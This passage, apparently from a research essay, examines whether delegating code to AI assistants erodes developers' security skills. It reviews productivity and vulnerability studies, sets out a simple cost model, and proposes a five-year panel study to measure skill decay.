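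The two sides disagree most about whether developers will still need to judge what AI finds. Echo's three models first produced 446 findings, but only 121 distinct issues remained after checks removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and code that an attacker couldn't reach. If tools can eventually do this sorting reliably, few developers will need the skill. Otherwise, developers will need more of it than before, because there will be more findings to judge and the easy flaws will be gone.

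Finally, people have to act when the tools fail or aren't available. News of the PHP flaws leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites. Someone at each organisation had to judge whether the danger justified that. Unlike compilers, AI tools can also be unavailable because a safety filter blocks a request. Anthropic's filters rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts in Wu's benchmark, and a person investigating a live attack is likely to send requests that look dangerous.

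Not every developer needs this skill. Compiler engineers and some security researchers still read assembly language, and other developers rely on them. Large companies could keep a few security specialists in the same way, but a firm with five developers may not have any. There may also be fewer specialists in a generation that delegates coding to AI, if specialists have usually learned by writing and fixing a lot of code as ordinary developers.

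## Whether productivity gains outweigh the security costs

A firm could accept that its developers are losing security skill and still decide that delegating code to an assistant is worthwhile. Every firm limits what it spends on avoiding vulnerabilities. If an assistant saves enough time, the firm can tolerate some extra flaws, or use part of the time saved to find them.

Many executives believe that AI is worth it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shopify made using AI effectively "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Developers often agree. One engineer interviewed by Bappy and colleagues said tasks that used to take a month or more now take a week, and the one who called himself lazy about security still thought the trade-off was worthwhile. Several said they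 check code more carefully when it is going into production, which is a sensible way to limit the damage.

Developers aren't in a good position to judge whether the productivity gains are worth the security risk. They notice the time they save every day, but a flaw they release may go undiscovered for years, and it may harm someone else.

### How much time assistants save

In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. In February, METR (2026) reported signs of the opposite from a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The ten developers who had also taken part in the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took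 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, but it could not account for the tasks they had kept out.

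People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Gains in speed can exceed gains in value because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth their time before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered. Even the estimates of value may be too high, since developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR (2026) also analyzed seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimated that they had finished the tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, but it considers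 this a soft upper limit on the real gain.

These figures are also from early in the year, and the models have improved since. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what those using Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much time AI saves in total. But if ordinary programming has benefited even half as much from the newer model, estimates from the spring are already too low.

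### More code than finished software

Company records show clear gains in how much code developers produce. Most of these records count pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers usually review before merging them into a program. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests over four months than they otherwise would have. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% is in addition to any gains from those.

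In a study by He and colleagues, a software company's technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. After ten months, they were close to that target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and continued to rise as she used it more. This is closer to a best case than to a typical one, because the company put no limit on AI use and had made the number of merged pull requests a public target. The gain was concentrated in newer projects and barely present in old ones. That supports the conjecture in *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) that AI saves time on new code but saves little on mature code, or even slows work on it. The conjecture would help explain the slowdown in the 2025 trial, where developers were working on mature projects they knew well.

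The gains shrink when researchers count finished software instead of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The table shows their estimates of how much developers' output grew after they had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from line completion to autonomous agents:

| What developers produced | Compared with before |
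|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. More new apps appeared, but judging by ratings and downloads, people didn't spend more time on new apps in total. The marketplaces don't include software that companies write for other businesses or for themselves, and users of that software may have gained more.

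*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, but the number of tasks they completed didn't rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Both papers attribute this to the work that people still have to do, and Chen and Stratton found that review in particular had become a bottleneck.

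AI research may be an exception. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively credited AI with most of the current acceleration.

For most firms, however, the amount of code has grown faster than the amount of finished software. This weakens the economic argument for AI coding assistants, because firms earn money from finished software, while any line of code they release could contain a vulnerability.

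### A simple cost model

Two formulas show how a firm could weigh the time it saves against the flaws it releases:

net gain = value of time saved − loss per vulnerability × change in released vulnerabilities

released vulnerabilities = amount of code × vulnerability rate × (1 − detection rate)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a team writes 100 units of code for a project, 2% of the units contain a vulnerability, and reviewers find half of those. The team releases

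100 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0

vulnerabilities. With an assistant, the team writes 150 units for the next project. The rate is still 2%, but reviewers have more to read and trust the code more, so they find only 40%. Now the team releases

150 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8

vulnerabilities, an increase of 0.8. If the assistant saved $3,000 of the developers' time, the firm breaks even when each vulnerability costs it $3,000 / 0.8 = $3,750. At $1,000 per vulnerability, it comes out $2,200 ahead. At $10,000, it loses $5,000.

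The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The assistant saves $3,000 in every case.

| Case | Code | Rate | Detection | Released flaws | Break-even loss per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 2% | 50% | 1.0 | – |
| Assistant, reviewers less careful | 150 | 2% | 40% | 1.8 | $3,750 |
| Assistant, reviewers as careful as before | 150 | 2% | 50% | 1.5 | $6,000 |
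| Assistant writes safer code, reviewers less careful | 150 | 1% | 40% | 0.9 | None |
| Assistant, less careful reviewers and an AI scanner | 150 | 2% | 76% | 0.72 | None |

The last two cases have no break-even point because the firm both saves time and releases fewer flaws. With 50% more code, it releases fewer flaws whenever the share of code that is vulnerable and gets past review falls by more than a third, whether that improvement comes from the assistant, the reviewers or a tool.

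The scanner in the last row finds 60% of the flaws that reviewers miss, which reduces the number released from 1.8 to 0.72. A real scanner probably would not do that well on flaws like the one in the profile endpoint. Even if it did, comparing this result with the first row would understate the assistant's risk, because the firm could have bought the scanner without the assistant. The original team would then have released 0.4 flaws instead of 1.0. The scanner makes delegation much more worthwhile, but delegation still adds 0.32 flaws, so it saves money only if a flaw costs less than $9,375.

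### What the data can fill in

Time saved is the best-measured part of the model, though estimates vary widely. The amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, since it grew by 30% in the firms Chen and Stratton studied and to 17 times its earlier level among the developers Demirer studied. A firm has to measure the vulnerability rate in the same unit as the code. If an assistant writes ten lines where a person would have written two, a lower vulnerability rate per line can still mean more vulnerabilities per feature.

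Evidence on the rate of security flaws is mixed. Experiments with developers found little difference between code written with and without AI. In open-source projects, a scanner reported an average of 1.78 new security problems a month before the developers adopted the AI editor Cursor and 3.76 afterwards, according to *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025). These warnings are unconfirmed, and the increase may come from more code instead of worse code. If the warnings are real, the cause hardly matters to a firm. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that the gain in speed from Cursor was temporary, but a 30% rise in warnings of all kinds and a 41% rise in the code's complexity persisted. A firm in that position would still bear the cost of the flaws after the time savings ended.

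*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that projects that adopted agents without having used AI editors first added 77% more lines of code and had 18% more scanner warnings. Projects whose developers already had AI editors gained little extra speed from agents.

The model also leaves out the old vulnerabilities that AI fixes. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests, which projects accepted or rejected without discussion. About 98.5% of them made no net difference to the number of vulnerabilities, and agents fixed common types of flaw about as often as they introduced them. Undiscussed changes are probably simpler than average. Still, a firm that uses some of the time it saves to have AI find and fix flaws in its old code could end up with fewer vulnerabilities in total, even if each new project contains more.

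Detection is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the flaws that reviewers missed. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than human ones did. Yet developers didn't undo or repair merged changes any more often than before. This may mean that quality held up, but it may not reflect missed security flaws, because developers usually undo a change when something has visibly broken.

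Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. Reviewers at those firms may have been more careful than those at He's company, which rewarded the number of merged changes. Or the code may have been worse, giving them more to comment on.

The loss per vulnerability may be the hardest input of all, because most flaws cost little and a few cost a fortune. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 flaws in 100 cost $100 each to fix and the other one leads to a $1 million theft. The average is about $10,000, so the firm in the example should not delegate. But after 50 projects, it has released 40 extra flaws, and the chance that none of them was the expensive kind is

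0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

About two thirds of firms that made this bad trade would therefore think it had gone well, because they would have saved $150,000 and spent $4,000 fixing the extra flaws. Firms can't easily learn that the trade is bad unless they also look at what happened to the unlucky third.

### What the firm's sum leaves out

If someone steals a website's passwords, the firm has to investigate, repair the site and perhaps compensate people or pay a fine. Its users may have a thief trying the same passwords on their email and bank accounts. Suppose a vulnerability causes $10,000 of damage on average, of which the firm pays $2,000 and its users $8,000. With 0.8 extra vulnerabilities and $3,000 saved, the firm gains

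3,000 − 0.8 × 2,000 = $1,400

Counting everyone's losses, the result is

3,000 − 0.8 × 10,000 = −$5,000

A firm that correctly weighed its own costs and benefits would delegate coding to AI assistants, but people would be worse off overall because the firm doesn't bear all of its users' losses. Customers could discourage this by choosing safer software, but they usually can't tell which software is safer. Making firms liable for more of their users' losses would bring firms' interests closer to those of people overall.

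The calculation should also include benefits to users, such as lower prices or getting a feature six months earlier. For a hospital whose old software keeps losing records, a new system with a few more vulnerabilities might still be an improvement. The marketplace data don't suggest that users of ordinary apps have gained much so far, although an app with very few users also puts few people at risk.

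A firm that tries an assistant for three months measures the time saved by developers who learned their trade without it, so the trial also misses any cost that arises if their security skills fade later. In the model, suppose each vulnerability costs $5,000 and reviewers' detection rate falls from 50% to 40% over five years. In the first year, delegation adds 0.5 vulnerabilities per project and the firm gains $500 per project. By the end of the five years, it adds 0.8 and the firm loses $1,000 per project. Ending delegation would then be difficult, since the firm would be relying on people who had lost practice.

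However, AI is also improving. If the vulnerability rate in the assistant's code fell from 2% to 1.5% over those five years, the team would release 1.35 flaws per project despite its weaker reviewers. The firm would then gain $1,250 per project, more than at the start. A modest improvement in the tools can outweigh a serious loss of human skill, as long as the tools introduce fewer of the flaws that people used to catch.

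### Who pays to train juniors

Even a firm that wants skilled reviewers in ten years has a reason to let other firms train them. Security skill is useful to almost any employer, so a developer who has it can leave for a better offer. Suppose a firm spends $30,000 of senior developers' time training a junior, who then brings her employer $50,000 more than her pay over the following years. If there is a 50% chance that she leaves as soon as she is trained, the firm can expect only $25,000 back.

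Firms have trained juniors anyway, partly because juniors do useful work while they learn. If this junior fixes $20,000 worth of small bugs during her training, the firm comes out $15,000 ahead on average:

20,000 + 25,000 − 30,000 = 15,000

If an agent can fix the same bugs for next to nothing, the $20,000 disappears and the firm loses $5,000 on average by training her. Employers as a group would still gain $20,000, because she is worth $50,000 to whichever one she works for. AI can therefore make training unprofitable for each firm without making trained developers less valuable. The junior could pay for her own training by accepting lower wages, but $30,000 is a lot to give up at the start of a career, especially for a skill she fears AI will replace.

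Total employment shows little sign of such a change so far. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on the number of people a firm employs, and their data, which end in March 2026, rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so firms could have cut 10% of engineering jobs, mostly those of newcomers. Firms could also replace juniors with more experienced people without changing their total headcount, so these figures are not a good test of entry-level hiring.

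Productivity alone doesn't give firms a clear reason to prefer experienced developers. In He's data, AI raised output by similar amounts at every level of seniority. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with the largest gains among the less experienced. Those experiments tested older tools that completed code as people typed, and the advantage may have shifted to experienced developers with agents. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) cites data from Anthropic as a sign of a two-track market, in which experienced engineers gain more and more while newcomers have agents do the work and underperform.

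*Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by Adaptavist, a software company. Nearly half thought AI was making software development a less attractive career, and three in ten said it was already holding back their own. The problems they mentioned included a lack of hands-on learning and a "verification tax", the extra work of checking what AI produces. The survey results aren't hiring figures, but these worries could by themselves cause a shortage of developers if they put people off entering the profession.

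### Whether new skills replace the old ones

Optimists reply that developers are exchanging one set of skills for another. *From Determinism to Delegation* argues that agents free engineers to work on harder problems, while people still control a program's architecture and make the final judgement of its quality. In an article by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, Josh King, technology chief of the AI firm &above, says developers' "actual job is now evaluators of code". Developers at his company spend about half their time on review, and a project that used to have three or four open pull requests now has more than 20.

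According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), employers increasingly expect new recruits to know how to use AI already, and they value creative problem-solving and knowledge of the business over the coding skills they used to put first. For example, a developer who understands a hospital well enough to ask who should see each record may prevent more harm than one who can write a perfect database query.

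If developers become expert evaluators of AI's output, the deskilling claim would be largely wrong about security. But research that He and colleagues summarise has so far found that experienced developers are still the ones who can evaluate and debug that output, and that access to AI widens the gap between them and everyone else. These experienced developers presumably learned by writing code, so the result doesn't show whether a newcomer could become as good an evaluator by another route.

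*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* proposes teaching that route directly, by training developers to break down tasks, write prompts, review the results and decide when not to delegate. This seems worth trying, but the same problem of who pays remains, since a good evaluator can leave for another firm as easily as a good programmer. Firms would also have to reward the new skill. A developer at He's company who spent an afternoon tracing where a user ID came from would have helped its customers, but she would have merged fewer pull requests that month.

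## How the effect could be measured over a career

If developers are trading the ability to write secure code for the ability to evaluate AI's code, they should get worse at security tasks without AI and better at them with it. A study therefore needs to estimate how several years of heavy rather than light delegation to AI change a developer's later security performance, both with and without AI.

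Nobody can observe that effect in one person, because she either delegated heavily in those years or she didn't. Researchers have to compare groups that would have scored the same if they had delegated the same amount. With invented detection rates, the result might look like this:

| Previous five years | Tested without AI | Tested with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Light delegation | 60% | 85% |
| Heavy delegation | 50% | 88% |
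| Effect of heavy delegation | −10 points | +3 points |

In this example the deskilling claim is true, yet heavy delegators do slightly better as long as the AI works. Everyone has to use the same tool in the assisted test, or the results would partly reflect differences between tools.

Scores achieved with AI help can't be used to measure how well people would do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted performance overestimated how well they would do alone.

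The comparison is with light delegation because hardly any professional developers avoid AI altogether. Researchers need to define "heavy" and "light", such as agents writing at least 80% of a developer's code for heavy delegation and at most 20% for light. They should take these figures from records of people's work, since organisations can easily encourage practice without tracking how much of it happens. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots practise flying manually. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator could not determine how often pilots did so, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026).

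### Testing the four parts of security awareness

A multiple-choice test is the easiest way to measure knowledge. Ngambeki, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Secure Programming Concept Inventory*, tried 225 questions on 690 students and kept 35, covering ten areas of secure programming. They dropped questions that students found too easy or too hard. Experienced professionals might get nearly all of the remaining questions right, and if they did, the test couldn't detect a small decline. A knowledge test also can't show whether developers think of security unprompted.

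To measure unprompted attention, researchers can set a task that never mentions security, such as storing passwords or building the profile endpoint. This works properly only once per person, and by the second year of a long study every participant would know that it was about security. In a pilot for the password study by Yardim and colleagues, a student found out by opening the final questionnaire before finishing the task. Researchers could make security less obvious by also grading the code on speed and readability. Pass-or-fail results are also noisy. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of people who protect passwords unprompted would take about 900 people per group, though several tasks per person would reduce that.

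Reviewers' detection is easiest to test with planted vulnerabilities, because the researchers know what is there. They can combine hits and false alarms into one number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The reviewer who caught 60% of vulnerabilities and wrongly flagged 5% of safe changes has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. When vulnerabilities became rarer and she raised her threshold, she caught only 17% and wrongly flagged 0.2%, which gives −0.95 + 2.88, again about 1.9. She had become more cautious about flagging code, but no less skilled. If she had instead caught 45% and still wrongly flagged 5%, her d′ would be 1.5, indicating a loss of skill.

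Measuring one person's d′ precisely requires many code samples. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 clean cases give a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half of the flaws. At five minutes a case, that test would last nearly 17 hours and still couldn't reliably distinguish a d′ of 1.9 from one of 1.5. A large study can instead give each person 20 or 30 cases and compare groups. Tests with planted flaws cover only the kinds of vulnerability that researchers thought to include.

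Researchers can ask the reviewer how sure she is of each verdict. If she is 85% sure on average but right 65% of the time, she is overconfident by 20 points. She would look perfectly calibrated if she answered "65%" every time, so researchers should also check whether she is more confident in her correct verdicts than in her wrong ones.

### What developers' own ratings can measure

Asking developers to rate their own skill would be much cheaper. The most thoroughly tested questionnaire is the Secure Software Development Self-Efficacy Scale (SSD-SES), by Votipka, Abrokwa and Mazurek (2020), in *Building and Validating a Scale for Secure Software Development Self-Efficacy*. They drew up 58 statements from published security frameworks and the advice of 22 security experts, then cut the list to 15 after surveying developers. Nine are about finding and dealing with vulnerabilities, such as "I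 can identify potential security threats to the system", and six are about communicating with others. Developers rate their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

The ratings partly match developers' security backgrounds. Developers who had never found a vulnerability scored 18% lower on the first nine statements than those who had found one, but those who reported security training didn't rate themselves significantly higher. Votipka and colleagues proposed the scale as a stand-in for skill, and said the most important remaining task was to test whether it tracks real improvement.

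In the Gemini experiment by Jost and colleagues, participants' SSD-SES scores didn't predict how secure their code was. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.92 times the odds of avoiding a flaw (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.09).

The scale has two further problems as a test of deskilling. A developer who hasn't noticed that her skill is fading will give herself the same rating as before. The wording "I can" also doesn't specify whether she has an assistant, so she might rate herself higher after getting one, even if she has learned nothing. The scale is more useful alongside a detection test, because comparing the two can show whether developers' confidence changes with their results.

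### Why vulnerability counts don't isolate the developer

Public repositories contain years of work by millions of developers, so counting the vulnerabilities in them might seem like a shortcut. The trouble is that the count depends on the assistant as well as the person. Suppose an assistant puts a vulnerability in 4% of its changes and the developer catches half of them, so that 2% of changes go out with a vulnerability. Some years later, a better assistant does so in 2% of its changes and she catches only a fifth. Now 1.6% go out with one:

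0.02 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.016

Her repository has become safer even though her detection rate has fallen from 50% to 20%.

Separating AI-written code from the rest helps only a little in measuring developers' security awareness. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) scanned projects before and after 302,600 AI-written commits. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and most of the problems were signs of poor structure, not security flaws. A commit doesn't record the suggestions a developer rejected, so it can't show how many flaws she caught.

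Counts of known vulnerabilities rise when people look harder. AI tools now find flaws that went unnoticed for years, so the number reported in a project could jump without any change in its developers' security awareness.

### The cohort problem

Comparing "AI-native" developers with older ones runs into a difficulty that more data can't solve, because three quantities depend on one another:

calendar year = year of entry + years of experience

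In 2026, a developer who started in 2024 has two years' experience and one who started in 2016 has ten. If the newer developer does worse on a security test, the cause may be AI or having eight fewer years of experience. Researchers could compare the newer developer with people who had two years' experience in 2018, if anyone had tested them then. But those people worked with different languages and frameworks, and heard about different attacks.

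Suppose developers gain two points on a test for each year of experience and nothing else affects their scores. A developer who started in 2016 will score 16 points higher than one who started in 2024. Now suppose instead that experience has no effect, that each year's entrants are two points worse than the previous year's, and that everyone improves by two points each calendar year. The 2016 entrant is again 16 points ahead, and each person again gains two points a year. Both explanations predict the same score for every developer in every year, but new developers are getting worse only under the second.

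A sudden break between developers who entered the profession in different years would be more informative than a steady trend. If those who entered in 2023 did far worse than those who entered in 2022, the extra year of experience would be unlikely to explain the gap. But AI use spread over several years, and some of these developers had studied during the pandemic, which could also have affected their results.

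Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing developers who entered the profession in the same year but delegate different amounts of work to AI assistants. These developers have equally long experience and take the test at the same time. Researchers then have to account for developers partly choosing how much to delegate.

### Testing the same developers every year

In a panel study, researchers would test the same developers each year without AI and record how much they delegated to AI between tests. This would show whether heavy delegators' scores fall more than those of light delegators who started with the same scores. The before-and-after colonoscopy study couldn't show that because it had no comparison group. Annual testing is realistic, since licensed operators of US nuclear reactors already have to pass an operating test every year, as Gan and Gan note.

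The nearest example comes from schools. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues using 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. They estimate that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores. Researchers have so far collected only part of the equivalent data on developers. Sergeyuk and colleagues analysed two years of activity logs, and Vella and Blincoe surveyed the same engineers twice, but neither team tested skill.

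Researchers using a panel study can mistake the direction of cause and effect. A developer who is losing interest in programming may delegate more to an AI assistant *because* her skill is fading. Researchers can partly check this by seeing which change came first, but yearly measurements may be too infrequent to show the order.

Luck in the first test can also make a later drop in scores look like forgetting. Suppose nobody loses any skill, but 30% of the variation in first-year scores is luck. Developers who scored 10 points above average on the first test will score about 7 points above average on the second, as if they had lost 30% of their extra skill. Gan and Gan suggest scoring the two halves of each test separately and using one to correct the other, since good luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other.

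### Taking AI away at random

Researchers could avoid self-selection by randomly assigning some developers to work without AI, say one day a week, and testing everyone after a year or two. Higher unassisted scores in the assigned group would show that regular practice preserves skill. They wouldn't show the full effect of delegation, because both groups would still delegate on the other four days.

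Getting people to work without AI is the hard part. In METR's follow-up trial, one developer didn't complete any of the tasks assigned to be done without it. A participant in Jost and colleagues' pilot cancelled after learning that their group couldn't use AI, so the researchers stopped telling people that the study compared AI tools. Even then, seven of the 60 people in the no-AI group used it during a task that usually took about two hours. Enforcing a ban on AI for a year would be much harder.

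METR has considered randomly assigning developers, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI. This would reduce the problem of people withholding tasks they didn't want to do by hand, but more developers might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. Some developers might also ignore their assignment. If that halved the difference in how much practice the two groups got, it would roughly halve the effect too, and researchers would need about four times as many people to detect it.

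METR's trials measured speed, not skill. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied knowledge workers who went without language models for four days, kept diaries and then gave interviews. This method can show how much people depend on AI, but four days is far too short to show whether practice restores a skill.

### Introducing a tool to some teams first

When a company buys a new assistant, it could randomly decide which teams get it first. Gan and Gan propose a study of this kind, in which teams receive an automated checker at different times and everyone takes regular tests without it. If four groups of teams started six months apart, comparing the first and last groups just before the last one got the tool would show the effect of 18 months' use.

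After that, no team is left without the tool, so a loss of skill that takes five years to develop would be out of reach. Many developers also use other assistants already, in which case the new one might hardly change how much they delegate. And people on the same team tend to resemble one another. With ten people per team and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' scores, the study would need 45% more participants:

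1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

Several research teams have used staggered adoption without randomisation, comparing open-source projects that adopted agents with similar projects that hadn't. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) followed each Java project for six months before and six months after the month of adoption. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* also used monthly data. This method assumes that, without agents, adopters would have followed the same trend as the comparison projects. It also measures projects rather than individual developers, and a project's contributors can change. Demirer and colleagues tracked individual developers but measured output, which can rise while skill falls.

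### What bans and outages reveal

Italy suddenly banned ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, so careful and careless developers alike lost access. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared the GitHub activity of 88,022 people in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing access reduced developers' output by 6.4% and what the paper calls skill acquisition by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing and discussing code rose by 9.6%.

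"Skill acquisition" here means using new programming languages, and nobody tested what the developers knew, so the result may not show that AI helps them learn. A developer can publish code in an unfamiliar language because ChatGPT wrote it, so the measure may fall when ChatGPT becomes unavailable even if she was learning nothing.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reported different results for the same ban. It covered only the days around the start of the ban and used Austria, France and Spain for comparison. According to Bonabi and colleagues' summary, the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of work, and less experienced developers improved on both. The short window may have missed slower effects, while the four months that Bonabi and colleagues studied gave other events more time to affect the results.

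Even a perfect study of a ban on AI would mainly measure how much worse developers do without it today. To show that delegating work to AI had made them worse, researchers would need to know how well each developer would have done without AI before first using it. They could compare heavy and light users during the ban, but those groups may have differed before they started using AI.

Outages have the same weakness and are usually shorter. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* used Reddit posts to study users' reactions to a ChatGPT outage in December 2024. After Claude went down on 24 February 2026, a start-up founder claimed that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. Even if productivity did fall, people may simply have taken a break until Claude came back. Gan and Gan add that the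 event that disables a tool may also make the work harder, so poor performance doesn't necessarily reflect lost skill. To find out what developers can do without AI, researchers can switch it off for a test instead of waiting for an outage.

### How many developers a study needs

Suppose heavy delegation lowers unassisted scores by 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2). The average heavy delegator would then score at about the 42nd percentile of light delegators. That is a small effect for one person, but it could matter across a profession. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

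2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Those 392 have to be there at the end. If a fifth of the remaining participants drop out each year, about a third are left after five years:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328

The study would therefore have to recruit 392 / 0.328, or about 1,200 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.5 would require recruiting only about 190 per group, while detecting an effect of 0.1 would require nearly 4,800.

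The assumption that a fifth of participants drop out each year may be optimistic. Of the 158 engineers in Vella and Blincoe's first survey, 95 (60%) completed the second six months later. If 60% stayed on every six months, about seven of 1,200 people would be left after five years. Dropout often slows after the first round, but a study this long would have to pay its participants.

Researchers would also need to contact many developers. Sergeyuk and colleagues invited 1,231 developers who had already agreed to hear about research, and received 67 completed surveys. At that rate, recruiting 2,400 people would take about 44,000 invitations. A large company or a group of employers could send that many, but it would be hard for a single university.

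Testing developers at the start would reduce the number of people the study needs. If first and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first score removes 36% of the variation in the final one, so about 770 people per group would be enough instead of 1,200. It would still be safer to recruit 1,200, since dropout and changes in people's habits could easily make the extra people necessary.

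### A five-year study

A feasible study of skill decay could start with 3,600 professional developers who entered the profession between 2014 and 2021, so they learned to program before assistants were common. Agents would write at most 20% of the code for 1,200 of these developers and at least 80% for the other 2,400. Researchers would match the groups on year of entry, type of work and first test score, and use logs to check how much coding each person continued to delegate to agents.

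They would then randomly assign half of the heavy delegators to one AI-free day a week. This makes three groups of 1,200: light delegators, heavy delegators, and heavy delegators with a practice day. The practice day raises the share of code that someone writes by hand from 20% to 36%:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36%

Light delegators write about 80% of their code by hand, so the practice day closes only about a quarter of the gap between heavy and light delegators. If skill depends on the share of code written by hand, heavy delegation would have to lower skill by 0.75 standard deviations for the practice day to preserve 0.2. Finding no benefit from the practice day would therefore be weak evidence against decay. Because developers were assigned the extra day at random, a benefit would be strong evidence that practice matters.

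Participants would take a supervised four-hour test at the start and then once a year. Two programming tasks that don't mention security would come first, because the later parts would reveal the subject. Participants would then review 20 code changes without AI, five of them with planted vulnerabilities, and say how sure they were of each verdict. After a short knowledge test, they would review 20 more changes with AI. Participants would know after the first year that security mattered, so they would score higher on attention to security than they would in normal work, but the differences between groups could still be useful.

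Paying participants $100 an hour for roughly 13,300 test sessions would cost about $5.3 million. Employers would also bear the cost of slower work on AI-free days.

The greatest risk to the study is that light delegators will disappear as agents improve. Some employers restrict AI to protect confidential code, and their developers may be more likely to remain light delegators. These developers also have less say in how much they delegate, which reduces self-selection. But such employers may care more about security in general, so researchers should compare each one with a similar employer that allows heavy AI use.

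The study would also miss any skill that heavy delegators lost before it began, and it could not test whether newcomers fail to learn security in the first place. To test that, employers could randomly assign new recruits to work with or without AI for their first six months, then give them all the same tests without AI over the following years.

### Keeping the tests comparable as tools change

Heavy and light delegators take the same test each year, so a harder test in 2030 wouldn't by itself create a difference between them, but it would make it hard to tell whether either group had declined since the start. Researchers could split the participants at random into two halves, give each half a different set of planted flaws in the first year, and swap the sets in a later year. Each flaw would then appear in both years, but nobody would see the same one twice. If participants found 60% of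 these flaws in both years but only 50% of new flaws added in the later year, the new flaws would be harder, and the developers would be no worse at finding flaws than before.

The flaws should also remain relevant. A question about one framework's settings may be useless in five years, but a missing check on who owns a profile will probably still be a vulnerability. Researchers could run current AI tools on the new material each year and include some flaws that the tools miss, because people will most need to find those.

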